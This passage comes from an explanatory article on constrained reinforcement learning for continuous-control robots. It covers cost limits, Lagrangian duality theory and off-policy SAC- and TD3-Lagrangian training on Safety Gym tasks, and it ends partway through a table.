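# Constrained reinforcement learning with cost limits in continuous action spaces: how the limit is enforced during off-policy training

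## What is a cost limit, and how does an off-policy agent learn?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a fixed limit. Reward measures progress on a task. Cost counts events that ought to be rare, such as collisions, entries into forbidden areas or speeds above a threshold. The approach suits robots and vehicles, whose actions are continuous quantities (wheel forces, joint torques, steering angles) and whose mistakes can do damage. The more data-efficient algorithms for such machines train off-policy, which means they learn from stored experience, most of it gathered by earlier versions of the agent. Off-policy training makes the limit harder to enforce because the agent usually checks its compliance against a learned estimate of cost, which can be wrong.

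### A wheeled robot among hazards

The example here is Car, a small simulated robot from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this suite of robot tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a standard benchmark for learning under safety constraints. Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely. It must drive to a goal on a flat floor, and when it arrives, the goal moves to a new place. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot should stay out of. They aren't solid, so the robot can drive through them.

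At each discrete time step, the agent receives a *state*, a list of numbers that describes its situation. Here the state contains readings from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and similar sensors, plus a simulated lidar that shows where the goal and the hazards lie. The agent then chooses an *action*, here two numbers between −1 and 1 that set the force on the left and right wheels. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It usually gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, and the agent draws its action from that distribution.

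The environment then returns a new state, a reward and a cost. Car earns a small reward for each movement towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it. The cost is 1 for each step the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode, one run of the task, lasts 1,000 steps, and the software shuffles the layout before each episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. The episode cost is the number of steps the robot spent inside hazards.

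An agent trained only to maximise reward can exceed the cost limit by a wide margin. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a rebuilt and enlarged version of the suite, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The agent reached an average return (total reward per episode) of 32.57 and an average episode cost of 58.91, more than twice the benchmark's usual limit of 25.

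### The limit as a formal problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c and a limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

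maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the randomness of both policy and environment, and the sums run over the steps t of an episode. A CMDP may carry several costs, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues fold all unsafe events into one, and most of the later work does the same.

Learning algorithms mostly work with discounted sums instead, in which a reward or cost t steps ahead counts only γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a hazard 100 steps away weighs about 0.37. Discounting keeps sums finite in tasks without an end and makes them easier to estimate, but it changes the meaning of the limit, since 25 units per episode and 25 discounted units are very different allowances. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert an episode limit into a discounted one with the formula

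discounted limit = d × (1 − γ^T) / (T × (1 − γ)),

where T is the episode length. For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99 the result is 2.5. The conversion is exact only if cost arrives at an even rate. A robot that stayed clean for 500 steps and then spent 60 steps in hazards would have a discounted cost below 0.4, measured from the start of the episode, while breaking the episode limit by a wide margin. Off-policy methods soften this problem by averaging the discounted future cost over all the states that the policy visits, late ones included.

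Designers can limit other things than the average. The main options are:

- **Average episode cost:** the plain sum of costs, averaged over many episodes, is at most d.
- **Discounted cost:** the discounted sum, averaged in the same way, is at most a limit on that scale.
- **The worst-case tail:** the average over the worst fraction α of episodes (the conditional value at risk, CVaR) is at most d.
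- **Every episode:** no single episode's cost exceeds d.
- **Every step:** in each state, the expected immediate cost of the policy's action is at most d.

The first two are the weakest. If nine out of ten episodes have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 250, the average is exactly 25 and the policy satisfies the limit.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for using a limit instead of subtracting a penalty for each hazard from the reward. The first is that no one can work out before training which penalty weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns to accept the hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. The figures for Car show the difficulty. A constrained version of PPO, which Ji and colleagues trained on the same task, reached a return of 14.57 at an episode cost of 9.84. If the only choices were this policy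 and the reckless one, the constrained policy would score higher only when the penalty exceeded about 0.37 per hazard step. That threshold can't be derived from the requirement "at most 25", and it would change with a different robot or layout. The second reason is that, under a limit, the agent gains nothing from further caution once the robot is safe enough.

Their second reason is that a fixed trade-off ignores the need for safety during training, which they say constraints also resolve. That claim is too strong, because a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as the same paper concedes, does not by itself describe how to stay among them while the agent is still exploring.

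A more basic objection is that a limit only moves the problem of specification from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can be learned from human judgements, just as reward functions can. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a reward would. The specification problem still arises in practice. When Li and colleagues gave simulated cars a higher cost for collisions than for leaving the road, the cars drove off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. Li and colleagues then went back to using the same cost for every kind of failure.

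### Actor, critics and replay

A typical off-policy agent for continuous actions contains several neural networks. The *actor* represents the policy. For Car, it takes the state as input and outputs a mean and a spread for each wheel force, and the agent samples its action from the resulting bell curves. The agent also has two kinds of *critic*. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost.

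The critics learn by *temporal-difference* updates. Suppose the robot took action a in state s, incurred cost c and arrived in state s′. The algorithm draws a fresh action a′ for s′ from the current actor and forms the target

y = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′).

It then adjusts the critic so that Q_c(s, a) moves closer to y. If the robot was in a hazard (c = 1) and the critic estimates the discounted cost from the next state at 3.0, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. If the critic had output 3.5 for the original state and action, the update raises that output. The reward critic learns in the same way from r. These updates can happen before the episode ends, because each needs only one observed step and the critic's own estimate of what follows. However, any error in the estimate for s′ enters the training target for s, and from there spreads to the states before it.

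Training can also become unstable because the critic's targets depend on its own estimates, so each update changes the targets too. The usual remedy is a *target network*, a second copy of the critic that changes more slowly and supplies the estimate for s′. In Li and colleagues' settings, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic, so halving a gap between the two takes about 140 updates.

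The data come from the *replay buffer*, which stores each transition's state, action, reward, cost and next state. Li and colleagues keep up to a million transitions in their navigation experiments and draw random batches of 256 for training. In the general textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes both the buffer and the target network as ways to stabilise training.

Old records remain usable because the only part of the target that depends on the policy is the next action, a′, which the algorithm draws from the current actor. The transition itself records what the environment did when the robot applied certain wheel forces in a certain place, and that stays true whichever policy chose the forces. However, the mix of situations in the buffer does become outdated, because it reflects where earlier policies drove, and the critic may have to estimate costs for actions that none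 of them tried. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this mismatch between the buffer and the current policy among the causes of error in off-policy cost estimates.

The algorithm uses the critic to improve the actor. It cannot query the critic for every possible action and take the best, because Car's two forces are continuous and have infinitely many combinations. A coarse grid does not scale. Ten settings per wheel give 100 actions for Car, but the simulated humanoid in the same family of tasks has 17 action dimensions, and ten settings for each would give 10^17 actions. Instead, the algorithm computes how Q_r would change if each component of the action rose slightly, then adjusts the actor's parameters to shift its actions in the direction that increases Q_r. By the chain rule, the gradient for the actor is the gradient of the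 critic with respect to the action, multiplied by the gradient of the action with respect to the actor's parameters.

The same method works for cost. If a hazard is ahead on the left, more force on the left wheel turns the robot right and lowers Q_c, and the gradient of Q_c with respect to the action reflects this. The raw cost can't provide a useful gradient because it is either 0 or 1, and so is flat almost everywhere, whereas the critic's estimate of an average over possible futures varies smoothly. The actor therefore relies on the critic both to evaluate its actions and to determine how to change them. If the cost critic wrongly estimates that changing an action in some direction lowers the cost, the actor moves in that direction.

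Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, combines these parts and is the base of most of the off-policy methods discussed below. Its actor maximises

E[Q_r(s, a) − κ log π(a|s)].

The second term, weighted by κ, rewards randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps trying different actions instead of settling too early. SAC also trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because training the actor to maximize a critic's estimate tends to favor actions whose value the critic overestimates. The constrained version adds a cost critic and subtracts its estimate from the objective, multiplied by an adjustable weight called the Lagrange multiplier.

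### What reuse of data buys

On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from data the current policy has just gathered. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, PPO gathers 20,000 steps (20 episodes), makes at most 40 update iterations on them, then discards them and starts again. This helps with enforcing a limit because the agent can add up the costs of those episodes directly, without relying on a critic's estimate. The policy that gathers the data is also the policy being tested, so training cost and test cost are the same.

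Training can require many steps of interaction with the environment. Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car agents for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and their four-legged robot for 100 million steps. A Point or Car agent that incurred a cost of exactly 25, the limit, in every episode would still spend 250,000 steps inside hazards during training. Those steps do no damage in a simulator, but on a physical robot or a car in traffic, each one takes time and may involve an accident.

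An off-policy agent uses each step far more often than an on-policy agent does. In Li and colleagues' navigation runs, the agent makes one update per step on a batch of 256 transitions, so each stored transition is used in training about 256 times on average. Wu and colleagues make 20 updates per step on most of their tasks. Reuse is especially important for learning about cost, because an agent that discards its data has to keep entering hazards to keep learning about them. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods without a replay buffer are "fundamentally limited" in how far they can reduce unsafe events during training, although they tested only on-policy algorithms.

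### The test tasks

Nearly all the experiments in this field use two families of simulated tasks. The first is navigation. Safety Gym provides navigation tasks for three robots, Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. Point has one control for turning and one for driving. Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press the right button among several, or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels, with no hazards at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2. The running example, in which Car must reach a goal at level 1, is called CarGoal1. Button tasks add moving obstacles and a cost for pressing the wrong button.

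The second family is *velocity-limited locomotion*, which Safety-Gymnasium includes alongside navigation. A simulated body, such as a hopper, ant or humanoid, earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost when it moves too fast. Reward and cost conflict at almost every step, whereas in navigation they conflict only near an obstacle. The cost signal is also far more frequent, so it is easier to learn.

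The results of Ji and colleagues for PPO and for its Lagrangian version, PPO-Lag, with a limit of 25 per episode, give an idea of the difficulty:

| Task | PPO: return | PPO: episode cost | PPO-Lag: return | PPO-Lag: episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 32.57 | 58.91 | 14.57 | 9.84 |
| PointGoal1 | 26.32 | 48.20 | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| CarButton1 | 15.74 | 398.81 | 0.11 | 11.87 |
| Ant, velocity limit | 5,899.64 | 943.57 | 3,221.90 | 5.43 |

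The unconstrained ant breaks its speed limit in well over 90% of its steps. The constrained ant obeys the limit but loses a little under half of the return. On PointGoal1, the constrained agent exceeds the limit. On CarButton1, it meets the limit with a return close to zero. It has learned to avoid costs by doing hardly any of the task, so a low cost is hard to interpret without the return.

These tasks are still in use. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tests on Point Button, Car Button, Point Push and four velocity-limited bodies. Settings differ between papers, so the numbers are not always comparable. The usual horizon is 1,000 steps with a limit of 25. Li and colleagues use 400 steps and a limit of 10 for navigation, but each of their steps covers 2.5 times as much simulated time, so the permitted share of time in hazards is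 still 2.5%. For locomotion, they give a limit of 5 per 1,000 steps in the main text and 25 in the appendix, a fivefold difference that they do not explain. The definition of cost also varies. Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step above the speed threshold, whereas Wu and colleagues use the speed itself as the cost and set the limit at half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reaches after a million steps.

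Li and colleagues add a third, harsher test in simulated traffic, where a car must overtake on a two-lane road or turn left across a junction without traffic lights. A collision has a cost of 10, and the cost limit per episode is 0.01, which allows an average of one collision per thousand episodes.

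## Why does a Lagrange multiplier work in principle?

With a fixed penalty weight w, the agent maximises its return minus w times its cost. Nobody can derive the right w from the cost limit alone, as the figures for Car illustrated.

Suppose an agent can learn only two policies and has a cost limit of 25 per episode. The safe policy earns 0 at a cost of 0, and the fast policy earns 10 at a cost of 50. With w = 0.1, the fast policy scores 10 − 5 = 5 and beats the safe one. With w = 0.3, it scores 10 − 15 = −5 and loses. The preference switches at w = 10/50 = 0.2, a ratio that depends on the returns and costs of policies the agent has not yet learned. Weights on either side of 0.2 also give poor results, because the agent incurs a cost of either 50 or 0 when the limit allows 25.

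The same problem shows up in full-sized tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each weight. The weight that brought cost down to the limit depended on both the task and the limit. Even the weight they selected for each limit often left the average cost above or below it. With a limit of 25, the average cost was 4.75 on Point Circle and 28.05 on Point Push.

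Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalty weights in deep learning in general. In their example, a classification network had to have at least half of its parameters at zero, and finding the right penalty weight by bisection search took seven full training runs.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) its expected cost, on the same scale as the limit d. The *Lagrangian* is

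L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can do. This is the same as using a fixed penalty, with λ in place of w. The Lagrangian method differs because it also treats λ as a variable of the problem.

For each policy, λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest value of L is J_r(π), reached at λ = 0. Maximising this smallest value over policies is therefore the original constrained problem, written as max over π of min over λ.

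Lagrangian methods solve the problem with the order reversed. The *dual function* is

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and the *dual problem* is to minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0. For any λ, D(λ) is at least as large as the best return within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has L(π, λ) ≥ J_r(π). The dual problem looks for the lowest of these upper bounds. It has one variable per limit, however large the policy network is, and D is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ. Where a single policy maximises L, the slope of D is d minus that policy's cost. Moving downhill on D thus means raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below, which is the basis of the practical update rules.

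In the example, L is 25λ for the safe policy and 10 − 25λ for the fast one. D(λ) is the larger of the two, a V-shaped function with a minimum of 5 at λ = 0.2. The agent can achieve this value by picking the fast policy half the time, which earns it 5 on average at an average cost of 25.

The minimising value, λ\*, is the return that the agent would gain per unit of extra cost allowance. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 increases the best mixture's return by 0.2, to 5.2. With a limit of 60, the fast policy is already within bounds, so further allowance adds no return and λ\* is 0. On a plot of best return against permitted cost, λ\* is the slope at the limit. In the plots that Spoor and colleagues drew from their sweeps, the curve for Point Circle is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 40 to 30 reduces return only a little, while tightening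 it from 20 to 10 reduces it a lot.

If the best unconstrained policy exceeds the cost limit d, the best constrained policy has a cost of exactly d. A policy with a cost below d could mix in a little of the unconstrained optimum, earn more reward and still meet the limit, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in a short proof. The exact solution therefore has no safety margin, and any error in measuring cost can put the agent over the limit.

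### Why there is no duality gap

The lowest upper bound could still lie above the best return within the limit, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. If the gap is positive, the dual problem gives the value of a different problem from the one the designer posed. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions, but constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. For example, if one policy passes a hazard on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their steering angles leads straight through it.

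Ramirez and colleagues show that in a non-convex problem, there may be no weight on the constraint that gives the right answer, not even the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But minimising cos x + w sin x gives x = π/2 for every w below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every w above 1, which stays further below the limit than necessary.

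Reinforcement learning can avoid a duality gap because policies can randomise. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The second requirement is called *Slater's condition*.

Their proof describes a policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

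ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t p(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The discounted return is then the integral of r(s, a) ρ(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, and the discounted cost has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ, although neither is linear in the policy's parameters. In addition, the set of possible occupancy measures is convex. A weighted average of two of them is again the occupancy measure of some policy, one that chooses each action in a state as often as the averaged ρ prescribes. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) includes a version of this result for continuous states.

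Let P(d), which Paternain and colleagues call the perturbation function, be the best return achievable at limit d. Take the best policies for two limits, d₁ and d₂, and average their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. The policy with the averaged measure has a cost of at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ and a return of μP(d₁) + (1 − μ)P(d₂). The best policy for the intermediate limit has at least this return, so P is concave. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope is λ\*, and its height at d is the minimum of the dual function, so that minimum equals P(d).

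Slater's condition ensures that this line is not vertical, so the optimal multiplier λ\* is finite. The further below the limit a policy can get, the lower the upper bound on λ\*. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the bound λ\* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ) for rewards between 0 and 1, where ξ is the margin by which some policy stays below the limit. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 for a margin of 1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. A robot that can stand still outside the hazards has the whole limit as its margin. Since cost is never negative, a limit close to zero leaves almost no margin.

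Concavity also helps check experimental results. On the velocity-limited hopper, Spoor and colleagues found a curve that is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again above that. The true P(d) can't have this shape, because alternating between a low-cost and a high-cost policy from one episode to the next would do better where the curve dips. The dip must come from imperfect training or noise in the estimates.

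The result depends on having one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the agent must meet the limit under the worst of a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap is positive in this example and becomes zero when the range is reduced to a single model. A designer who wants the limit to hold despite differences between simulator and robot therefore can't rely on the 2019 theorem.

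### Deterministic policies and limited networks

The argument so far requires randomised policies, and engineers may not want a machine that makes safety-relevant choices at random. Without randomisation, the two-policy agent can do no better than the safe policy, which earns 0, while the dual value is 5. Such gaps are common when there are finitely many states and actions, and finding the best deterministic policy in that setting is NP-complete.

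In continuous state spaces, however, Rozada and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero even if only deterministic policies are allowed, under Slater's condition and *non-atomicity*, which means that no single state has a positive probability of being the first or next state. They build on a theorem from *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) that every policy in a non-atomic problem has a deterministic counterpart with exactly the same expected return and cost. Roughly, the policy can use variation in the state instead of a coin flip to vary its actions. For example, if the agent chooses between fast and safe only once, at the start, it could go fast when the sixth decimal of its starting position is even and safe when it is odd.

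Rozada and colleagues call non-atomicity a mild assumption because physical systems usually contain noise. However, a simulator with deterministic physics violates it, since each action leads to one next state with certainty. A smooth network would also have difficulty representing a rule that depends on the sixth decimal place.

The convergence proof requires more than the duality result. The regularised action values must be concave in the action and must not change too steeply with it, and the function approximation error must be bounded. These conditions suit problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. For the version that learns from samples, the guarantee requires a number of simulated runs that grows as 1/ε^18, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the number of runs by about 260,000. The algorithm did better in practice than this bound suggests,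 and it settled within the cost limit on a navigation task and a fluid-control task.

A neural network policy raises a further problem because it can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if it can match any policy to within ε in every state, where the distance is the total absolute difference in action probabilities. The loss from using such a network is then at most

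(B_r + λB_c) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the price for a slightly tightened limit. With both bounds at 1, λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, out of a maximum discounted return of 100. They also tested the effect in a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, by forcing the policy to treat neighbouring cells alike. The gap grew as the groups of cells became larger, and with the largest groups the agent failed to learn the task.

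But the standard actors in continuous control are not ε-universal for small ε, as Paternain and colleagues concede, because their networks output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a bell curve, which has one peak. If swerving left and swerving right are both good and driving straight is bad, a curve wide enough to cover both good actions also covers the bad one. Partly for this reason, *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, a network that builds an action by removing noise step by step and can represent several peaks. For ordinary SAC actors, the theorem holds at best approximately, and the size of the error is unknown.

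### The right multiplier does not pick out the right policy

Suppose that all the conditions hold and someone supplies the exact λ\*. In the two-policy example it is 0.2. If the agent picks the fast policy with probability p, the Lagrangian is

10p − 0.2 (50p − 25) = 5,

whatever p is. The correct mixture, p = 0.5, does maximise it, but so does always driving fast, at twice the permitted cost. An algorithm that maximises r − 0.2c has no reason to prefer one to the other. Any other λ gives a definite answer, and the answer is wrong: always fast below 0.2, always safe above it.

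*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is not limited to toy problems. Every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, but other policies may maximise it too. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution, whereas a constrained one often has only randomised solutions. In those cases the Lagrangian at λ\* has several maximisers, some of which can break the limit.

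Adjusting λ step by step doesn't remove the difficulty. In this example, λ starts at 0. At each step, the agent finds the best policy for the current λ, and then λ changes by 0.0024 × (cost − 25). The fast policy raises λ by 0.06 per step until it reaches 0.24. There the safe policy is best, and λ drops back to 0.18. λ then keeps alternating between 0.18 and 0.24, and the agent between fast and safe. A smaller step narrows the swing in λ, but the policy still switches between fast and safe. All the values in this calculation are exact, so the cycle doesn't come from estimation error.

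*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier's objective for a fixed policy is linear in λ. The exact minimiser is therefore also all-or-nothing: zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value if the cost is above it.

Over the whole cycle, the agent averages a cost of 25 and a return of 5. The classical guarantees for primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ, therefore apply to a mixture of all the policies from the run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture is impractical, because deploying it requires storing every intermediate policy and drawing one at random, and the policy drawn might break the limit badly. They show a standard primal-dual method cycling on a problem with only two actions.

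Their remedy is to add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness with weight τ, which makes the maximiser unique for every λ. In the two-policy example, the best response becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp((50λ − 10)/τ)).

With τ = 1, p falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.18 to 0.27 at λ = 0.22, and the same update with the same step size now settles at λ = 0.2 and p = 0.5. In general, the added term introduces a bias that grows with τ. SAC contains a term of this kind, but for a different purpose. The proofs of Lu and colleagues cover only tables of action probabilities and policies built on linear features. For these policies, a method that makes one policy update per multiplier update needs on the order of 1/ε^5 updates for its final policy to come within ε of the optimum, or 1/ε^3.5 if it starts from a well-prepared policy.

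### Making the multiplier an input to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching by treating λ as part of the state, so that the policy becomes π(a | s, λ). During training, the algorithm samples values of λ from a range, and the agent learns to maximise r − λc for each of them. The agent adjusts λ in response to the limit only in operation. It runs for a fixed number of steps with the current λ, raises or lowers λ according to the cost it has just incurred, and continues with the new value as input.

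In the two-policy example, the trained agent drives fast when λ is below 0.2 and safely when it is above. In operation it alternates between the two, and its long-run average cost is 25. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has exceeded the cost limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about trajectories. With probability one, the long-run average cost meets the limit, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size for λ.

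A simulated agent using the method had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a plane, and it did so in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. An ordinary primal-dual method, which has to relearn its policy after each change of λ, responded more slowly on a simpler three-state version of the task. In one cycle, λ crossed the switching point around iteration 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around iteration 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. The augmented policy reacts at once because it has already learned the response to every λ.

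The method requires the agent to learn a family of policies instead of one, and to measure cost after deployment. Its guarantee also covers only the long-run average cost. Half of the episodes in the example still have a cost of 50, which is acceptable if cost represents motor wear but much less so if it represents collisions.

### What the theorems assume

Several of the conditions behind these results fail in deep off-policy training. The first is that the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ, or comes within a known distance of it. Paternain and colleagues call this distance δ, and their final error bound includes it in full. A practical agent takes only a few gradient steps on the actor between updates to λ, and no one knows its δ. Proofs for methods that update the policy and λ together usually require λ to change so slowly that it can be treated as constant during the policy updates.

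The more serious gap is that the proofs assume accurate costs, which a learned critic may not provide. Lu and colleagues' main theorems use exact values in the updates. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues allow noise in the measured cost but require the measurements to be right on average. An on-policy agent can come close to that by counting the cost of fresh episodes. An off-policy agent that estimates its cost with Q_c has no such assurance, because the critic can consistently overestimate or underestimate the cost for a long time. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists this estimation bias and the lack of formal safety guarantees as weaknesses that SAC-Lagrangian shares with other off-policy methods.

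In the two-policy example, suppose the cost critic underestimates cost by 20%, so that the fast policy appears to cost 40, and both the actor and the multiplier use this biased estimate. The two policies now tie at λ = 0.25, and the best mixture drives fast with probability 25/40 = 0.625. The duality gap for the estimated problem is still zero and the estimated cost is exactly 25, but the true cost is 31.25.

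## What happens in one training step of an off-policy Lagrangian agent?

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) credits the method to Sehoon Ha and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to limit the cost of each time step. *WCSAC* restates it for the cost accumulated over a whole trajectory, and later papers use that version as a baseline.

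### The losses

After storing each new transition in the replay buffer, the agent draws a random batch from the buffer. For each next state s′ in the batch, it samples an action a′ from the current actor.

The two reward critics share the target

y_r = r + γ [min(Q̄_r1, Q̄_r2)(s′, a′) − κ log π(a′|s′)],

where a bar marks the slow-moving target copy of a critic and κ is the entropy weight. Each critic's loss is the squared gap between its output and this target, (Q_r(s, a) − y_r)², averaged over the batch. The cost critic has the target

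y_c = c + γ Q̄_c(s′, a′)

and the loss (Q_c(s, a) − y_c)². Its target has no entropy term, since random behaviour earns no discount on cost. The basic algorithm also has only one cost critic. Taking the lower of two estimates is the cautious choice for reward, but for cost it would be the reckless one.

The actor's loss is

J(π) = E[κ log π(a|s) − min(Q_r1, Q_r2)(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a)],

with states from the batch and new actions from the actor. Suppose Car is heading for a hazard and λ is 0.5. The critics rate driving straight on at Q_r = 12 and Q_c = 4, and steering round the hazard at Q_r = 11 and Q_c = 1.5. Leaving out the entropy term, the losses are −10 and −10.25, so the update shifts the actor towards steering round. At λ = 0.3 they are −10.8 and −10.55, and the actor shifts towards driving straight on. The two actions tie at λ = 0.4. Only differences between actions matter here, so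 adding 10 to every cost estimate would change nothing.

SAC usually adjusts the entropy weight as well, with the loss

J(κ) = κ E[−log π(a|s) − H₀].

This lowers κ when the policy is more random than a chosen minimum H₀ and raises it when the policy is less random, so κ is a Lagrange multiplier too. Yang and colleagues advise a low H₀, or no minimum, for safety-critical tasks because a policy that stays random keeps taking risks.

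The multiplier's loss is

J(λ) = λ (d′ − E[Q_c(s, a)]),

where d′ is the limit on the discounted scale. One gradient step with learning rate η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (mean Q_c − d′)).

If the batch mean is 3.1, d′ is 2.5 and η is 0.001, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.5006. This update depends on the level of the estimate, so adding 10 to every Q_c would push λ up without end. Wu and colleagues stress that reward estimates can be far off and still improve the policy as long as they rank the actions correctly, whereas a small error in the cost estimate can move λ in the wrong direction.

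In short pseudocode:

```
initialise actor π, critics Q_r1, Q_r2 and Q_c, their target copies,
           an empty buffer D and a multiplier λ ≥ 0
repeat:
    sample a from π(·|s), apply it, observe r, c and s′
    store (s, a, r, c, s′) in D
    for each gradient step:
        draw a batch from D and sample a′ from π(·|s′)
        move Q_r1 and Q_r2 towards y_r
        move Q_c towards y_c
        sample new actions a from π(·|s) and lower J(π)
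        lower J(κ)
        λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − limit))
        move the target copies slightly towards the critics
```

C is the measure of cost used to update the multiplier. In the version above it is the batch mean of Q_c, but many implementations use the cost of recent episodes.

### The deterministic variant

TD3-Lagrangian makes the same additions to TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger published in 2018. Its actor μ outputs a single action for each state, and the agent adds random noise when it gathers data. The reward target becomes r + γ min(Q̄_r1, Q̄_r2)(s′, a′), where a′ comes from a target copy of the actor, plus a little clipped noise. The actor's loss is

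J(μ) = E[−Q_r1(s, μ(s)) + λ Q_c(s, μ(s))].

OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains both the SAC and TD3 variants. They share the code for λ, but the TD3 actor uses only the first reward critic's estimate, while the SAC actor uses the lower of two critics' estimates. TD3 also updates its actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can adjust to the last policy change.

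### Converting the limit into the critic's units

Designers usually state the cost limit per episode, but Q_c is discounted, so comparing it directly with a per-episode limit of 25 would be a serious mistake. With γ = 0.99, an average Q_c of 25 corresponds to a cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 over a 1,000-step episode, which is ten times the limit.

Li and colleagues use a conversion formula that turns a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps into 2.5. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) also converts its episode budget into what it calls "critic units". The number of steps T in Li and colleagues' formula must be the number of decisions the agent makes per episode. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) ran a rival method on tasks in which the robot repeats each action four times and so makes only 250 decisions per episode. For those tasks, the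 same limit of 25 converts to 9.19. Leaving the threshold at 2.5 would hold the agent to an episode cost of about 6.8.

The formula assumes that cost arrives evenly. The table below shows the effect of timing for three policies that each have an episode cost of 25. The table assumes a perfect critic that counts no cost after the episode ends.

| When the 25 unit costs occur | Discounted cost from the first step | Q_c averaged over all 1,000 steps |
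|---|---|---|
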